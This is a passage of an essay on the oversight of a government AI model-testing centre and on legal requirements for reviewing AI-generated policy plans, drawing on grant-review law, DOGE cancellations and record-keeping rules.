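Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the AI industry, or politicise judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others reply that a small office on $10 million a year needs powerful backers, and that being close to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money.

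Both could be right. A tester with direct access to the White House may stop a dangerous release that a published report would only have described afterwards. Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, since a detailed account of how a model carries out cyberattacks could help an attacker. The centre kept testing models for other agencies after the halt, so its work may still affect decisions.

The public can't tell whether officials follow the centre's advice, because a model released against its warning looks the same from outside as one it approved. By contrast, the American government publishes the results of its car crash tests, so an official who wanted to hide a bad result would have to explain why it was missing. The centre could publish a short verdict on each model and give the sensitive details to congressional committees in private. That would protect most secrets and still leave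 a record of whether officials followed the advice.

OpenAI, which the centre tests, has asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. The request shows respect for the centre, but OpenAI may also prefer a tester it already knows to security agencies that could delay its products.

### What makes a review count

A review must arrive before the decision, and a law can require this. Congress requires the head of the National Endowment for the Humanities to wait for an expert council's advice before approving or rejecting a grant application, unless the council takes unreasonably long. The council can let the head decide on grants of up to $30,000 without its advice, but these may total no more than a tenth of the year's funds, and the council still reviews them. A similar law for AI-generated plans could set a deadline for reviewers and exempt small pilots.

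The high rate at which the agency's heads accepted this advice is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the advice changed their decisions, since they might have agreed with the council anyway. The law also required advice before the agency awarded a grant but not before every cancellation, and DOGE did its damage through cancellations. A law on plan review should cover decisions to abandon a policy as well as to adopt one, because an AI-generated plan to close 50 rural clinics needs review as much as a plan to open them.

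Emergencies need a shorter version. In the ship case, the military could have let the aircraft take off but forbidden anyone to board until someone other than the analyst had traced the cargo claim to its source, which might have taken one phone call. A rule like this works because it covers only the claim that everything else depends on and delays only the step that would be hardest to undo.

Written reasons make it more awkward to ignore a reviewer. Under bank supervisors' principle of effective challenge, reviewers should have enough standing to force changes, but they can lose that standing when a new minister arrives, as McDonald did when DOGE arrived. A duty to answer reviewers is harder to remove. If McDonald had been able to object in writing, and DOGE had been obliged to reply before the letters went out, someone would have had to explain why an anthology about the Holocaust was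 a waste of money. DOGE might have given an absurd reason and sent the letters anyway, but the authors could then have taken that reply to a judge in April 2025 instead of waiting for documents that emerged the following March.

Such a duty depends on good records. The US National Archives advises agencies to keep AI prompts and outputs they rely on in making decisions, according to FedScoop. Raskin and Garcia argue that a law on presidential records also covers Trump's conversations with chatbots. Officials who know that a court may read their prompts could write fairer ones. Some will move their conversations to private phones, so the rules need to cover those too.

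Legal liability has so far fallen on the government rather than on the people who made the choices. The scholars sued Fox and his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, only in their official capacities, and the main order was to withdraw some letters. An official who expects to leave before the judgment has little reason to fear it. Personal fines might deter recklessness, but they could also make honest officials refuse every unfamiliar plan, including good ones. A milder rule would require the deciding official to sign a statement confirming that they have read the review and explaining why if they reject its advice. Nobody else should be able to sign for them.
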